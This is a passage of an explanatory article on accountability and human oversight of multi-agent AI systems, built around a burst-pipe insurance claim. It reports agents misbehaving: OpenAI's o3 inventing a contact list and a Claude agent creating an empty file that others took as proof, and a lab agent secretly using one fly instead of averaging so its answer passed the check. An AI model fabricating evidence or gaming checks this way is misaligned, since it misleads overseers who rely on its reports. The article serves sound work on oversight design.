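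- attribution, or establishing which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for that agent;
- authorisation, or making sure each agent acts with permission from someone entitled to give it;
- oversight, or keeping people able to follow what agents do and step in;
- evaluation, or testing whether the system is fit for use, both before and after it goes into service.

Much of their advice concerns systems that were still uncommon in mid-2026. The companies they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools. Many customer-facing systems ran only one agent at a time and passed it the whole original request, which left little to misunderstand.

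### An insurance claim in the first tier

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's house on 28 June. The customer reports it on 3 July and claims $18,000. The policy covers burst pipes only from 1 July, so the insurer owes nothing. Three of the insurer's agents handle the claim. A triage agent reads the documents, an assessment agent applies the policy, and a payment agent sends the money.

The triage agent writes that the customer "reported a burst pipe on 3 July". This is true, but the assessment agent takes 3 July as the date of the incident and approves the claim. Reid and colleagues would prevent this kind of communication failure with a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing freely. Their example claims form has fields for the claim number, policy number, date of the incident, amount and supporting documents. If the triage agent leaves the date of the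 incident blank, the assessment agent has to stop and ask.

A form can reveal a missing date but not a wrong one. If the triage agent wrongly enters 3 July as the date of the incident, every later agent will build on the mistake, which Reid and colleagues call a cascading failure. Their remedy is to check the final decision against the original request. Here, a checking agent would need the customer's documents as well as the completed form, so that it could catch the error from a plumber's invoice dated 29 June.

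The checking agent should preferably run on a different model from the triage agent, though even different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

A mixture of models also failed to prevent an error in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each shared file with its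 creator and the evidence behind it. In the insurance system, such a label would distinguish a date copied from an invoice from one that an agent had inferred.

The last risk in the claim is that the assessment agent, which has no power to spend money, asks the payment agent to send $18,000 and the payment agent obeys without checking. A program that misuses its authority on another's behalf is known in computer security as a confused deputy. To prevent this, the payment agent should check the insurer's records for a valid approval, and its permission to pay should cover only this claim and this amount.

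An agent's spending limit should also be checked at the moment of payment. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

The insurer can apply all these controls without anyone else's consent. It has less power over whether future models reason in language people can read, because that depends on how developers train them.

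Reid and colleagues present the controls as options to choose from based on cost and possible harm. The evidence for these controls is uneven.

| Control | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed forms between agents | Recommended | Poor communication causes many failures, but Reid and colleagues describe no comparison of one system with and without forms |
| Checking the result against the original request | Recommended | Later agents often miss early mistakes |
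| Using different models | Recommended | Models share many errors, and a mixture did not protect AI Village |
| Prompting an agent to argue against the majority | Tested | Research on conformity suggests that it makes agents less likely to follow the group |
| Narrow permissions, checked at each step | Established in computer security | Reid and colleagues give no measurements for teams of AI agents |
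| Complete records | Tested | Full traces helped Chen and colleagues identify responsible agents more often |
| Limits on each human reviewer's workload | Recommended | Studies of automation show that people come to trust it too much |

The case for checking against the original request rests partly on a 2025 study by Barrak, which Reid and colleagues cite. It examined a team with one agent to plan, one to act and one to criticise. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This shows that a critic on the team is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a separate check of the final result would work.

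### When another firm supplies the pieces

An insurer that runs all its own agents is like an Essex manufacturer, who employed his own spinners. If the insurer buys repair estimates from another firm's agent, it is more like a Norwich weaver, who bought yarn from a master. The weaver could at least measure the yarn, but an insurer that receives an estimate of $18,000 can't tell whether it is too high without the photographs, a second estimate or some account of how the agent reached it.

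Fixed forms are less reliable between firms, because each firm may read the same field differently. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer's agent ordering coffee with a delivery date of "03-07-2026" and a quantity of 18. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent has handled the form correctly by its own firm's rules.

Some remedies therefore require firms to act together. They have to agree on what each term means, how to settle disputes and whether to test their agents jointly. They also need a shared log that shows whether anyone has altered it. Each firm would sign the entries for its own agents, which would commit it to their accuracy but not prove them true. A supplier may object to revealing its methods or customers' data, though there are partial solutions. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the payments network, 13 banks improved fraud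 detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Most of the controls that Reid and colleagues list for the second tier are still proposals.

On the open internet, it may be impossible even to identify the responsible agent. No widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents, so an agent that cheats can return under a new name. A firm can limit what its own agent can do, or adopt voluntary identity standards and deal mainly with others that have done the same.

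### Delegating only what someone can check

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely, a rule they call contract-first decomposition. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent should divide the task again until each piece matches an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof.

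"Assess this claim" is hard to verify as a single task. An agent could divide it into three questions: when the pipe burst, whether the policy covered burst pipes on that date, and whether $18,000 is a fair price. The invoice helps establish the date, and the policy shows whether burst pipes were covered. The $18,000 can be broken down into a list of repairs and prices, but somebody still has to judge whether the whole floor needed replacing. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some work can't be checked precisely. They would give it to a more trusted worker, supervise it more closely or reserve it for a person.

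As with factored cognition, somebody must also check how the work was split. If the policy excludes houses that have stood empty for a month and none of the three questions covers this, all three answers could be correct and the payment could still be wrong.

When the delegating agent can't check a result itself, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an independent auditor, a vote or a cryptographic proof. The proof can show, without revealing a photograph, that an agent ran an agreed program on it, but not that the photograph is of the customer's house. A vote that rewards agents for agreeing with the majority could fail when most of them make the same mistake.

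### Responsibility along a chain

Suppose the insurer's agent asks a surveying firm's agent for an estimate, and the firm's agent sends the photographs to a specialist's agent. The insurer has no contract with the specialist and may not know the specialist exists.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts. The surveyor's agent checks the specialist's work and sends a signed report of that check with the estimate. The insurer's agent checks the estimate and confirms that the surveyor checked the specialist. If the specialist's error causes a loss, the insurer claims from the surveyor, who can then claim from the specialist. The Norwich weavers had much the same arrangement with the yarn masters.

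A signature shows that the surveyor vouched for the work, but the surveyor may have signed without looking. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want an independent body to certify how each firm checks its contractors. That body's own checks would also have to be good.

Permissions should also shrink along the chain. The surveyor's agent might receive access to only one claim's photographs, and could pass on no more than that. If someone then takes control of the specialist's agent, the damage stays small.

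In a long chain, a harmful request can also pass through many agents because it gives none of them a clear reason to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" at set points, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

Liability does not deter an agent, so the promise has to bind the company behind the agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the company put down a deposit before work starts and forfeit it if the work fails. The deposit has to reflect the risk, since $500 would cover little of a mistaken $18,000 payment.

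These proposals are still theoretical. *Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no experiments, and *AESP* (2026) describes its proposed payment system for AI agents as a conceptual framework that leaves implementation open.

### When approval becomes routine

Reid and colleagues' controls and the firebreaks both sometimes require a person to say yes or no, and that person may soon say yes to everything. Suppose the insurer has 200 large claims a day, and each needs human approval at three points. One reviewer working eight hours would have 48 seconds for each of the 600 approvals. If reading the documents properly takes six minutes, the reviewer can check only 80.

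Several hurried approvals can catch fewer errors than one careful one. Three hurried reviewers who each catch 40 per cent of errors will together catch 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 78 per cent, if they miss errors independently, while one careful reviewer might catch 90 per cent. The three will probably catch less than 78 per cent, because each may assume that the others have looked.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that an approval button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The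 researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

Showing the reviewer every step creates a different problem, because there can be too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which the five agents of Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. People who have to approve work under these conditions can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Passi and Singh add that better agents may make this worse, since people relax when a system is nearly always right.

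The fieldwork shows how hard it is to judge an agent's work, but Passi and Singh did not measure how often reviewers approve bad work. Reid and colleagues rely on older automation research, which found that people stop forming their own view of a task and that repeated requests reduce their attention.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Reid and colleagues would let fixed rules handle small, reversible actions and send people the large, irreversible or unusual ones. They would also set a maximum workload for each reviewer and slow the agents down when requests exceed it. Sending people fewer cases helps only if the system sorts them correctly. The burst-pipe claim looks ordinary with the wrong date in the form, so the insurer should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases the rules have passed.

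Tomašev and colleagues propose making approval more demanding when a case is uncertain, for example by requiring a written reason. They warn that too many such demands cause alarm fatigue, so routine cases should skip them.

Passi and Singh put more weight on what the reviewer sees. A researcher in the laboratory used a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, an error has already entered the data. For the burst pipe, the screen could show the reported date of the accident beside the dates of the plumber's invoice and the start of cover. A reviewer could spot the contradiction in a few seconds without reading the agents' messages.

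Reviewers also need the time and authority to stop the work. Even that may not be enough. OpenAI's staff investigated a genuine alert and still let the test continue. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skill they need to judge the rest.

These replies are recommendations, but a company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Reid and colleagues propose adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This gives the company a known total to compare against, which the yarn inspectors lacked, so their convictions could not show how much fraud they missed. The test has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches only 86 per cent of errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20 in a test (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since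 a reviewer who notices every missing signature may still approve a claim with the wrong date.
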